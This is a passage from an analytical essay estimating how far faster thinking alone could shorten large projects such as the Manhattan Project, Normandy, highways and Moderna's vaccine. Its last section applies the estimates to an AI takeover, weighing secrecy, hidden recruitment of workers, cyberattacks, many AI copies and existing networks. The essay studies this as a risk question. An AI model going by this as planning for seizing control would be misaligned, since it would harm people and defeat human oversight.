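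In Phase 3, about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers waited for some of them to catch COVID-19. They counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second injection, so no case could count until 42 days into the trial. By 7 November they had 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Two weeks later the total had reached 196, because infections were rising across the United States and more participants had passed the 14-day mark. If COVID-19 had been less common, the trial would have taken longer, even if the researchers had thought faster.

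The FDA also wanted a median of two months' safety follow-up after the second injection. Half the participants had received that injection by about 20 September, so the trial met this condition around 21 November. The infections and the follow-up were parallel chains, like the transformer and the building work in the factory example, so counting enough infections sooner would have saved little time by itself. If all the participants had joined on the first day, the two months would have ended in late October, about four weeks earlier.

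### Overlapping, risk and shorter reviews

COVID-19 products went through human trials much faster than others. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* (de Jong, Hermans and colleagues, 2024) examined 81 drugs and vaccines that European regulators authorised between 2012 and 2022. The median time from first human trial to authorisation was 7.3 years overall and 1.3 years for COVID-19 products. Moderna's vaccine took nine months from its first human trial to its American emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than a full licence.

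Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, supported six candidates, including Moderna's. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the companies saved time.

| Step | Ordinary practice | COVID-19 vaccines | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | Some during human trials, some replaced by data on similar vaccines | Not estimated |
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Overlapping | "Months", according to the health department |
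| Review of Phase 2 results at one company | About 6 months | 3 weeks | About 5 months |
| Safety follow-up before the regulator's decision | At least 6 months | Median of 2 months | About 4 months |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Not estimated |

The two savings with figures add up to about nine months, but the medians differ by six years. Overlapping the phases and animal studies must account for some of the rest, and shorter gaps between trials probably account for some too.

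de Jong and colleagues estimate that developing a product during an outbreak was associated with a saving of 5.4 years, and accelerated assessment by the European regulator with a saving of 4.0 years. These figures cannot be a breakdown of the time saved, because together they exceed the median of 7.3 years. Accelerated assessment mainly shortens the regulator's review, which does not normally last four years, so regulators may simply grant it to products that were already moving quickly. The outbreak figure combines political priority, public money and a large supply of infected people. An outbreak was not always enough, since Ebola products still took a median of 5.5 years.

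The company that cut its review from six months to three weeks did so without thinking any faster. It may have checked the data less thoroughly, but most of the usual six months was probably not spent thinking.

Public money let companies manufacture vaccines before they knew whether the vaccines would work. Moderna had received $2.5 billion in federal funds by December 2020, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Groves had taken a similar risk when he built full-scale plants for unproven processes. For Moderna, however, early manufacturing mostly affected how many doses were ready on 18 December, not the date of authorisation.

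Even so, by 31 January 2021 the companies had released only 63.7 million of the 300 million doses the programme aimed for. Representatives of one factory told GAO that they waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. If we count the project as finished when there is enough vaccine, rather than at authorisation, physical time makes up an even larger share of the total.

A low estimate is that faster thinking could have saved the two days spent on design. A high estimate adds all 23 days between the first count of infections and the application, plus three weeks for reviewing the early trials, assuming Moderna took as long as the company GAO describes. That makes 46 days, or 13% of the total, for a maximum speed-up of 1.16 times. The high estimate is probably too high, because the safety follow-up was still running for most of those 23 days. If the FDA had also reviewed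 the application instantly, the maximum speed-up would be 1.23 times.

### The work before January 2020

The 342 days start when China shared the genome, but a Chinese researcher had submitted a nearly complete version to a US government database on 28 December 2019. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* describes the documents that revealed this. This institutional delay lasted 14 days, seven times as long as the design work. In a CNN report by Dillinger, an expert said it could have set vaccine development back by critical weeks.

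The design took two days because researchers had already done the difficult part. The virus's spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and a vaccine works better if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape. While studying MERS, a related coronavirus that appeared in 2012, researchers found that two small changes to the protein hold it in that shape. Within a day of seeing the new virus's genome in January 2020, they made the same changes to its spike on a computer, without testing them first.

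Moderna had also spent years learning to make mRNA vaccines. Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded the company, lists earlier human trials of vaccines against influenza and cytomegalovirus, a common virus. According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had agreed, before the genome appeared, to do a practice run to see how quickly they could respond to a new virus. Moderna's fastest vaccine until then, for Zika, had taken 10 months to produce.

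The technology is older still. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that chemically altering one of RNA's building blocks stopped the RNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction, which had been a major obstacle to using it in medicine. Counting from then, the vaccine took 15 years, and about 6% of that time came after the genome's release.

Long preparation of this kind is normal for new drugs. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) studied drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. For 102 of them, they could trace the growth of research on the drug's target by counting scientific papers. The number of papers typically grows slowly at first, then exponentially, and then levels off. The researchers dated the start of each technology to the point where growth accelerated most, and considered it "established" from the point where growth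 slowed most.

| Milestone | Median time from the start |
|---|---|
| Technology established | 25 years |
| First human trial | 28 years |
| First approval | 36 years |

None of the drugs won approval before its technology was established. Those that entered human trials before that point averaged 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 for the others. Starting early may therefore have slowed the trials, although McNamee and colleagues caution that their data don't show cause and effect.

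If the 28 years before human trials count as planning, planning takes 78% of the time and the ceiling on the speedup is a factor of 4.5. But much of the research in those years consisted of experiments. For two hepatitis C drugs, the starting point is 1986, between the purification of the virus in 1985 and the cloning of its genome in 1989, both of which required laboratory work. Researchers studying the MERS spike protein also had to determine its structure, make altered versions and test them in mice. Better predictions could have reduced the number of versions they had to make, but probably could not have replaced all the tests.

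Counts of papers don't show how much time went to thinking and how much to experiments. Blekhman put the thinking share of biomedical research at 5%, and Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey gave 73% for a much broader category. If that share of the 28 years took no time at all, the saving would be between about one and 20 years, and the full 36 years would shrink by a factor of at most 1.04 or 2.3. Both estimates assume that the researchers were trying to develop the drug from the start, but many were studying basic biology with no product in mind. An earlier study counted from the paper that first described a drug's target or the compound itself, and found a median of 22 years instead of 36.

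The two-day design also depended on the new virus being a coronavirus. Viruses from 24 other families are known to infect people, and if the new virus had come from a less familiar family, researchers might have had to find the right changes to its proteins during the pandemic. Thinking and experiments would then have taken up more of the project.

### Challenge trials and earlier authorisation

Researchers could have tested the vaccine sooner with a human challenge trial, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. The trial might have taken about eight weeks: four between injections, two for immunity to develop and two to see who became ill. If it had started on the same day as Phase 3, the result would have come around 21 September, 47 days before Phase 3's first count of infections. But under the FDA's rules, the safety follow-up would still have lasted until late November, so authorisation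 would have come hardly any earlier.

A bigger saving would have required the FDA to accept less evidence of safety. A challenge trial that began alongside Phase 2 on 29 May could have finished around 24 July. Authorising the vaccine that day would have saved 147 days and made the whole project 1.75 times as fast. The FDA would have had safety data on about 700 people, most of whom had received their second injection less than a month before.

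There were serious reasons not to expose volunteers to the virus deliberately. Doctors had no reliable treatment for COVID-19, so a volunteer could have died. To limit that risk, researchers would have chosen young, healthy people, so the results would have shown little about the people who most needed protection. In Phase 3, the vaccine prevented 95.6% of cases in people under 65 but 86.4% in older people. But volunteers could have agreed to the risk, and COVID-19 had killed more than 1.6 million people by 11 December.

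Researchers had already run challenge trials for other diseases. To run one for COVID-19, they would have needed to prepare a suitable dose of the virus and get approval from ethics committees and regulators. In Britain, researchers first infected volunteers with the new coronavirus in March 2021, in a study that did not test a vaccine. A faster thinker could have written the trial's protocol in minutes, but someone with authority would still have had to decide that the risk was acceptable.

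Authorising the vaccine earlier without a challenge trial would also have been an institutional choice. Had the FDA done so on 7 November, when the first results were available, it would have saved 41 days. The agency required two months of follow-up because side effects from vaccines generally begin within six weeks and it wanted some assurance that protection would not fade quickly. It also worried that volunteers who had received the placebo would leave the trial to get the vaccine, making long-term effects harder to study.

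Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before testing it in a large trial. If the United States had authorised Moderna's vaccine when Phase 3 began, it would have saved 144 days, but nobody knew at that point whether the vaccine prevented COVID-19. The benefit would also have depended on how many doses Moderna could make that summer.

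## The cases compared

Moderna spent less than 1% of its 342 days designing its vaccine, while the stages before construction take up around three quarters of the total time for a major American highway. The two are much closer in estimates of thinking time alone, so these shares exaggerate how much more time faster thinking could save on highways.

An asterisk marks an entry that rests on judgement. The other entries come from recorded dates or public statements.

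| Case | Start and end | Planning share by label | Ceiling from the label | Thinking time, low to high | Speed-up ceiling, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | News of fission, January 1939, to Hiroshima, August 1945 | 56%* | 2.3* | 8–53%* | 1.08–2.1* |
| Manhattan Project under Groves | September 1942 to August 1945 | None recorded | | 6–34%* | 1.06–1.5* |
| Normandy invasion | 17 April 1943 to 6 June 1944 | 21% | 1.27 | 0–7%* | 1–1.08* |
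| Gulf War | 2 August 1990 to 28 February 1991 | 21% | 1.27 | 0–16%* | 1–1.19* |
| Ukraine's airfield strike | About 22 November 2023 to 1 June 2025 | Over 99.9% | Over 1,000 | Up to 67%* | Up to 3* |
| Major US highway | Start of planning to end of construction, 9–19 years* | 68–78%* | 3.2–4.5* | 7–36%* | 1.08–1.6* |
| Empire State Building | 4 August 1929 to 1 May 1931 | 9–14%* | 1.10–1.16* | 2–14%* | 1.02–1.16* |
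| xAI's Colossus | About 2 May to 1 September 2024 | None recorded | | No estimate | |
| New drug | Start of discovery to launch, 13.5 years* | 33%* | 1.5* | 10–43%* | 1.11–1.7* |
| Moderna's vaccine | 11 January to 18 December 2020 | 0.6% | 1.006 | 0.6–13%* | 1.006–1.16* |

The dates are the most reliable part of the table, although no public account describes the first day of the Ukrainian operation or of xAI's 122 days. The planning shares are less reliable, because each case needs its own rule for when planning stops. For Normandy, planning stops with the outline plan. The Gulf War figure adds the ten days Warden's staff spent on the air plan to the 34 days four officers spent on the two-corps ground plan. The Manhattan Project's 56% is a judgement, because nobody at the time called its first 44 months a planning phase. The highway and drug figures are published estimates for a typical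 project.

The estimates of thinking time are all judgements. The low estimate for the Empire State Building counts only the two weeks in which Lamb sketched the design. The high estimate for Ukraine assumes that preparations inside Russia took six months and that thinking filled the rest, so it is almost certainly too high. For drugs and Moderna's vaccine, the high estimate is larger than the planning share because researchers also have to think during the trials.

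### How classification changes the ranking

Highways have the largest planning share, apart from the Ukrainian strike, where one figure covers every kind of preparation. The Manhattan Project is next, then drugs, and Moderna's vaccine is last. Ranked by the high estimates of thinking time, the Manhattan Project is first, followed by drugs and then highways, while Normandy falls to last, behind the vaccine. On the low estimates, drugs, the Manhattan Project and highways are within three percentage points of one another, so their order means very little.

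Other reasonable choices would change the order again. If the Manhattan Project starts with Groves's appointment, the high estimate of its planning share is 34%, and it ranks below the highways. If all the time before the bombing of Iraq counts as planning, the Gulf War's planning share is 80%, larger than the highways'.

Among the cases with a usable breakdown, the ceiling for highways depends most on what counts as thinking time. To test how sensitive it is, suppose that only a quarter of the time before construction is thinking time. Nobody has measured the real fraction, but a quarter lies between the low and high estimates for highways, about 9% and 43%. These correspond to one year and five years of the 11.5 that a typical 14-year project spends before construction.

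| Fraction of pre-construction time that is thinking | Ceiling for a 9-year highway | Ceiling for a 19-year highway |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Three quarters | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Half | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| A quarter | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| A tenth | 1.08 | 1.07 |

If only a quarter of the preparation time is thinking, the ceiling falls from between 3.2 and 4.5 to about 1.2, roughly the same as the Gulf War's high estimate. Most of the fall comes from the first few months reclassified as waiting. If a tenth of the nine-year highway's preparation, about eight months, is waiting, its ceiling drops from 4.5 to 3.3. The same correction to Normandy's planning share would lower its ceiling only from 1.27 to 1.24. Mistaking waiting for thinking therefore matters most for the projects that seem to have the most to gain from faster thinking.

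If thinking made up a quarter of the labelled planning time in every case, the ceilings would fall to 1.16 for the Manhattan Project and 1.09 for drugs, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes because the fraction probably differs a lot between cases, and the labels don't show it.

### What the cases have in common

In nearly every case, people started carrying out the project before they had finished planning it. Some did this on principle. According to SHAEF, Morgan told his officers at COSSAC's first meeting that it was wrong to call them a planning staff, because the term implied "the production of nothing but paper". Highway projects come closest to finishing planning before construction starts, because builders usually cannot start until the state has the land, but the two phases still overlapped in Texas.

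Deliveries or biology usually set the finish date. The first atomic bomb had to wait for uranium, the Normandy landing for ships, and the ground attack on Iraq for VII Corps' vehicles. Moderna had to wait for infections among its vaccine trial's participants and for two months of safety data.

Without the first delay, there would often have been another. Eisenhower's report on the campaign, *Planning and Preparation*, explains that the month's delay for landing craft also gave the air forces more time for bombing and the navy time to train the crews. If the craft had been ready on 1 May, the Allies would have had to invade with less bombing and training or wait anyway.

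The largest time savings came from money, priority and parallel work. COVID-19 products went from first human trial to authorisation 5.6 times as fast as the typical drug or vaccine for an infectious disease, and contractors replaced the Minneapolis bridge in far less time than a major new highway takes. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because infected volunteers were plentiful during the pandemic and the bridge already had a route. Still, excluding the Ukrainian strike, even the high estimates in the table limit the speedup from faster thinking to a factor of only 2.1.

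Giving a force priority also takes time to have an effect. American forces in Britain received top priority for equipment in December 1943, but the extra cargo did not start moving until February and reached British ports in March, according to *The Completion of BOLERO*.

When work is done in parallel, faster thinking can also save money instead of time. The Manhattan Project pursued two routes to a bomb, and Ord notes that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Someone who had known in 1942 that plutonium would work could have dropped the uranium route and saved more than half the budget. But the first bomb would have been ready at about the same time, unless the money and workers this freed had sped up work at Hanford.

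### Where the cases differ

Wartime authority explains some of the differences. Groves could take land in weeks, while a highway department may spend years buying it. But authority over landowners and suppliers does not settle arguments between allies, and the British and Americans took 91 days to agree on COSSAC's instructions.

The amount of new thinking also varied. Lamb adapted an earlier tower, and Moderna used changes to the spike protein that researchers had worked out for MERS. The Manhattan Project had no earlier bomb to copy, and drug discovery usually starts without a known compound that works. Apart from Ukraine, these last two cases have the highest estimates of thinking time. This is only weak evidence that new kinds of projects need more thought, because that idea influenced the estimates.

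Landowners and campaigners can delay a highway through hearings and lawsuits, which follow a known procedure, whereas an enemy can make a finished plan out of date, as the Germans did by putting new obstacles on the beaches. Faster thinking may be worth more against an enemy, because planners can respond to each change sooner. The speed-up ceilings all exclude this advantage because they are based on everyone else behaving as before.

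Highways and drugs need permission from officials who are not trying to finish the project. In the military cases, the people who gave permission mostly wanted the operation to succeed, though they disagreed about when and where. Moderna's case was in between, because the FDA hurried its review but still insisted on the safety follow-up.

There are too few cases to show how much each of these differences matters, and the differences tend to occur together. The bomb and the vaccine, for example, both involved an emergency, a great deal of public money and a new technology.

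### Why an average would be misleading

The table has too few cases for the average planning share to serve as a base rate, because one decision about one case can change it a lot. Without the Ukrainian strike, seven cases in the table have a planning share, and the average is 31% (using the midpoint for highways and the higher figure for the Empire State Building). At that share, instant planning would make a large project 1.45 times as fast. Including the strike raises the average to 40% and the speedup to 1.66 times. Leaving the strike out but counting all the time before the bombing of Iraq as planning gives the same figures.

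More cases of the same kind would not solve the problem. A sample's average is useful when the sample represents a larger group, such as all the highways a state tried to build in a certain decade. Most of the cases here are famous projects with good records and do not represent any such group.

Many of the cases are also famous because they succeeded. According to Ord, all five major powers in the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb, but only the American programme, with British help, produced one before the war ended. A fair sample would include the other programmes, but they have no finish date from which to calculate a planning share. Similarly, the vaccine and drug rows cover only products that regulators cleared.

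Leaving out the failures could make the average planning share either too high or too low. If Flyvbjerg and Gardner are right that rushed planning leads to failure, successful projects probably have unusually large planning shares, which would make the average too high. But a project abandoned before building starts has spent all its time on planning, so leaving it out makes the average too low.

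People also chose the start and end dates after they knew which events had mattered. No bomb project began on the day Bohr brought the news of fission to New York, and that date is a natural starting point only because there was a bomb six and a half years later.

Official histories make similar choices. The Naval History and Heritage Command dates the preparation for Overlord from August 1943, and the operation itself from 31 May 1944, when the first ships sailed, to 14 July 1945, when the Allied command closed down. Between the Casablanca decision and that final date, planning took 23% of the time, or 55% if it includes preparation. In *Planning and Preparation*, Eisenhower mentions another milestone, 29 November 1943, when the plan was detailed enough for COSSAC to issue directives to the army commanders. If planning ended then, it took 54% of the 416 days between COSSAC's first meeting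 and the landing, instead of 21%.

### Evidence from commercial buildings

Large samples of comparable projects do exist for commercial buildings. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, studied about 260,000 American projects, using a commercial database that tracks each one from planning to completion or abandonment. The table gives average times for the projects that went ahead. Every row except the last gives more weight to expensive buildings. The shares are calculated from these averages because the study does not report a share for each building.

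| Type of building | Planning (months) | Construction (months) | Planning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 10.7 | 8.6 | 55% |
| Warehouses | 12.2 | 9.0 | 58% |
| Offices | 15.3 | 19.3 | 44% |
| Hotels | 17.6 | 20.3 | 46% |
| Blocks of flats | 19.2 | 20.2 | 49% |
| All, weighted by value | 16.7 | 17.5 | 49% |
| All, each project counted equally | 10.7 | 8.8 | 55% |

The shares are remarkably similar for such different buildings. They suggest that about half the time on an ordinary American commercial building is labelled as planning, a base rate much better supported than any from the historical cases. At that share, faster thinking could make a project at most about 2 times as fast if all the planning is thinking, and about 1.14 times as fast if only a quarter of it is.

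But the database, like the historical records, counts more than thinking as planning. Its planning stage includes public hearings, zoning approval and the search for a contractor. Developers also seem to use the time to see what the market does, and faster design would not help a developer who is waiting for prices to rise. Glancy and colleagues find that when local property prices rise by an extra 10 percentage points in a project's first year, its chance of reaching construction goes up by about 6 to 12 points.

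If a developer tries one project after another until one gets built, counting the abandoned projects raises planning's share of the total time from 55% to 71%. Developers gave up on 31% of the projects that had reached an outcome, or 37% by value, almost always before construction. They had spent an average of 23.6 months planning each one. There are about 0.45 abandoned projects for each finished building, which add 10.6 months of planning.

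Even the average planning time is uncertain. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) used an earlier version of the same database, with 82,303 projects from 1999 to 2010. It estimates that planning took about 17 months on average, or more than 28 months when weighted by cost. Both figures are well over 1.5 times those in the later study.

Millar and colleagues found longer planning times than the later averages, most likely because they allowed for projects still waiting to start, while the later averages include only those that had reached construction. Leaving out projects still in planning makes planning look shorter, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be missing. The studies also cover different periods and types of building. Combining 17 months of planning with the later study's construction time would give a planning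 share of 66%.

Older evidence suggests that planning took a smaller share of the time for factories. Millar and colleagues cite a 1960 survey in which new and expanded industrial plants took an average of seven months to plan and 15 to build, so planning took 32% of the total. They also find that planning time for commercial buildings increased by three to four months between 1999 and 2010, perhaps partly because of stricter regulation. But we can't treat the whole difference between 32% and the later figures as a trend, because a factory extension is a very different project from a hotel.

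Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects covers a much wider range, including dams, railways and nuclear power plants, but it cannot show what share of a project's time went to planning. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) measures duration from the final investment decision, when the owners commit to building, until the project goes into use. This is a sensible starting point for studying cost overruns, but it leaves out all the planning that led to the decision.

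### What a better dataset would record

A better dataset would start with a list of all the projects of a certain kind, made before anyone checked which had good records. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) did this for Dutch transport, listing every road, railway, tunnel and bridge project that cost more than €20 million and finished after 1980. Only 78 of the 161 projects had usable data, which is disappointing, but at least readers know how much is missing. Most studies of large projects use whatever data they can get.

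Projects missing from the data are unlikely to be typical. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) suggests that managers of projects with especially large overruns may have reason to withhold their data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that organisations willing to share good records are better managed than average. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) warns of bias in any database that leaves out proposals nobody carried out. The list should therefore include projects that nobody finished or even started.

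Someone should record the dates as each project goes along, using the same events for every project. This is difficult, as the commercial building data show. Field staff had to check on each project only once every six months during planning, so a recorded date could be months late. Millar and colleagues count from when the developer hires an architect, because few projects had an earlier date. Among projects with both dates, the developer announced the project an average of eight months before hiring the architect.

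Phases are too coarse to show what held a project up. A major highway can involve as many as 200 major steps before construction, according to Siggerud, so four phases hide almost everything. For each step, the dataset would need:

- the start and end dates
- the hours people worked on it
- the earlier steps it had to wait for
- the reason for any pause, such as a calculation, a delivery, a test result or a signature

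With the dates and the links between steps, a researcher could work out the critical path and how much time an instant calculation would save before something else held up the project. The hours would help show whether a month-long design task took a month of thought or two days of thought and a long wait. Two people should classify the pauses independently, because the difference between thinking and waiting is often a matter of opinion. If they often disagreed, the estimates would need a wide range.

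The dataset should also record alternatives. Ord drew a diagram of what the atomic bomb required, which separates steps that were all necessary from alternatives where one was enough. It shows, for instance, that a country needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, but not both. The diagram leaves out the order of the steps, as Ord acknowledges, so it cannot show how long any step delayed the bomb. Adding dates would fix this. It would also help to list work inherited from earlier projects, such as the MERS research behind Moderna's two-day design.

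The sample would have to be fairly large. Planning time for commercial buildings has a standard deviation of 11.7 months, more than its average of 10.7. An average taken from eight buildings picked at random would typically be off by about four months, and one from a hundred buildings by a little over one month. A hundred projects with 200 steps each would mean 20,000 entries, which may be why nobody seems to have collected such data. According to GAO, a contractor for the FHWA was reviewing about 250 highway projects from the 1990s in 2002, but only to find out what affected the length of their environmental reviews.

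Even a very detailed log would only let researchers estimate what would have happened with faster thinking. An experiment could measure part of the effect directly. A highway department could give extra engineers or better design software to half its new projects, chosen at random, and compare their opening dates with those of the rest. For major roads, the results would take 10 years or more. Warehouses would be a better place to start, since they take less than two years on average to plan and build.

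## Whether the record applies to an AI seeking power

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain control of the world and people would be unable to take it back. Nobody has ever seen one, so estimates of how long it would take have to come from something else. The historical cases suggest this argument:

1. Large undertakings have spent most of their time on physical work and on waiting for approval, money or agreement.
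2. An AI takeover would be a large undertaking.
3. So an AI that thought faster than people, but had no other advantage over them, would complete a takeover only modestly sooner.

The cases support the claim about past projects and campaigns fairly well, since even the high estimates allow a speed-up of at most 2.1 times, excluding Ukraine's airfield strike. It is much less clear that an AI takeover would resemble those projects and campaigns.

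Even if the argument is right, it limits how many times faster than people the AI would be, not how long a takeover would take. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, a two-year plan takes about a year and a half, and a two-week plan takes 11 days. The argument is therefore reassuring only if a takeover would take people a long time.

### Who argues this way

In online debates about AI risk, sceptics point out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production, and that any new weapon needs factories, raw materials and repeated tests. Some also doubt that an AI could keep power stations running without human workers. Their opponents reply that an AI could use what people have already built by hacking systems, or by hiring or tricking people.

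Most of the published work on slow steps is about economic growth or research, not takeover. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect slow tasks to hold back growth: "Production is constrained by the weakest links." Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that some research steps have to follow others, and that "no headcount can eliminate the time needed".

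On the other side, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They write that overall progress is "not constrained by the slowest-developing areas of technology". Their forecast is about technology, though they discuss takeover as one of several dangers that such progress could bring.

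### How a takeover might differ from past projects

Suppose a plan for taking power would take people 24 months, six for thinking and 18 for everything else. The table uses made-up numbers, in months, to show which way each difference would move the estimate.

| Change to the undertaking | Thinking | Everything else | Total | Total if thinking took no time | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
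| None | 6 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 1.33 |
| It uses existing equipment and networks | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Many copies of the AI help carry it out | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 1.5 |
| The AI has to raise money and find workers | 6 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| The AI has to work in secret | 6 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Opponents keep forcing changes to the plan | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |

An AI could choose a plan that needs little physical work, such as a cyberattack, which requires no new factory. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging one link can be enough to do great harm. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory by someone misusing AI. But taking control of a system is harder than breaking it. An AI that shut down a power grid would also cut off its own data centres, unless they had another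 supply.

People are also building data centres and robots for their own reasons. An AI that waited for them to finish could start with much of the physical work already done, as Moderna started with other researchers' work on MERS.

Copies of an AI could write code, operate machines or talk to thousands of people at once, but they would need robots or human help to load ships or pour concrete. The number of available robots might therefore matter more than the number of copies.

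An AI acting illegally would shorten a takeover by skipping the permits and public hearings that delay highways for years. But it would lack the money and legal powers that the US government used to speed up the Manhattan Project. It would have to earn or steal money and persuade people to work for it, perhaps without telling them the purpose. Many Manhattan Project workers also didn't know what they were building, but they knew they were working for their country's war effort.

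Secrecy usually slows execution. Working at several sites at once, as Groves did, saves time but leaves more traces, and a full rehearsal could reveal the plan. An AI could skip the rehearsal, but its plan would then be more likely to fail.

Opponents would lengthen the project but make fast thinking more valuable, because the AI could respond sooner to each of their moves. To show how hard it would be for people to keep up with rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century with the same technological progress but everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Similarly, if a government's ministers needed a week to agree on a response to a much faster AI, the situation might have changed several times by then. The government could use AI too, and the advantage would then depend partly on how many of its decisions still had to wait for people.

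### Speed, quality and number

The historical estimates apply to an AI that reaches the same conclusions as people, only sooner. A more capable AI might find a better plan, which can also shorten execution, as the simplified outer wall did at the Empire State Building. It might also find a security flaw that human experts would have missed however long they looked. The limits estimated from past projects do not apply to these gains.

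They do not limit the gains from extra workers either, but other things do. Trammell points out that with twice as many workers and machines, a factory owner can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second result is mostly worthless. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

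Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. A very accurate simulation of the factory would let them run more of the tests at once. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks the switch to AI could bring a large one-off improvement, but that the number of copies that could usefully work together at any moment would still be limited.

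A takeover could involve both research, such as inventing a weapon, and work closer to production, such as breaking into a thousand computers or guarding a hundred buildings. Extra copies of the AI would probably help more with the second kind, where doing the same thing many times is useful.

### Forethought's case for rapid growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their forecast depends mainly on the amount of AI research effort, not on how fast each AI thinks. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and the same performance needs only about a tenth as much computing power as the year before. Once AI matches human researchers, total research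 effort would grow far faster than it does now.

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after that point, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need roughly 600 times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for physical experiments and equipment, which gives 10,000. The growth in their scenario is a thousand times larger than the increase they think necessary.

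MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think this allowance is large enough. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. Researchers in other fields could reuse old data or run simulations, and with so much thinking available, they could design each experiment extremely carefully. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and automate them.

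But the factor of ten is an assumption, and extra thinking may not make up for slow experiments at all. By Amdahl's formula, research can speed up tenfold only if at least 90% of the time is spent on work that can be accelerated. The survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues implied a maximum speedup of 3.7 times for biomedical projects. The average across all fields might still reach ten, since mathematics could speed up much more.

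The paper illustrates tenfold acceleration by compressing the last century into a decade. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. By the estimates for the project under Groves, faster thinking alone would have cut the actual 35 months only to between 23 and 33. To finish in three months, the builders would also have had to pour concrete and make graphite about ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that technological change would not speed up everything equally.

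However, they expect physical work to speed up later, in what they call an industrial explosion. If robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could mine materials, build factories and make more robots, so industry could keep doubling without more human workers. The speed-up would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots.

This matters more for the historical comparison than the forecast about research does, because abundant robots could shorten physical time too. An AI that tried to take over after an industrial explosion would have far more equipment than one that tried before it. Concrete would still need time to set, but shortages of labour and machines would cause much less delay.

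### The weak-links model

Economists who expect slower change often cite the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the shuttle, even though its other parts worked. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones on this example, along with his remark that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

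In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy needs every task, so the slowest ones limit total output. If AI did some of the tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would increase by this factor:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In this formula, s is the share of spending on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The last column of the table applies the same formula to an economy in which AI does nearly everything.

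| σ | Software only (2% of spending) | All cognitive work (a third) | 90% of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for the speed-up ceiling, with a share of spending in place of a share of time, and it describes a project whose steps follow one another. When σ is close to zero, the project is more like the factory that has to wait for its transformer, where speeding up the other work saves nothing.

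Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for their main results, and they also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. So in this model, weak links delay very rapid growth but may not prevent it.

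The results depend on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the paper as preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will happen sooner than Jones will consider. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

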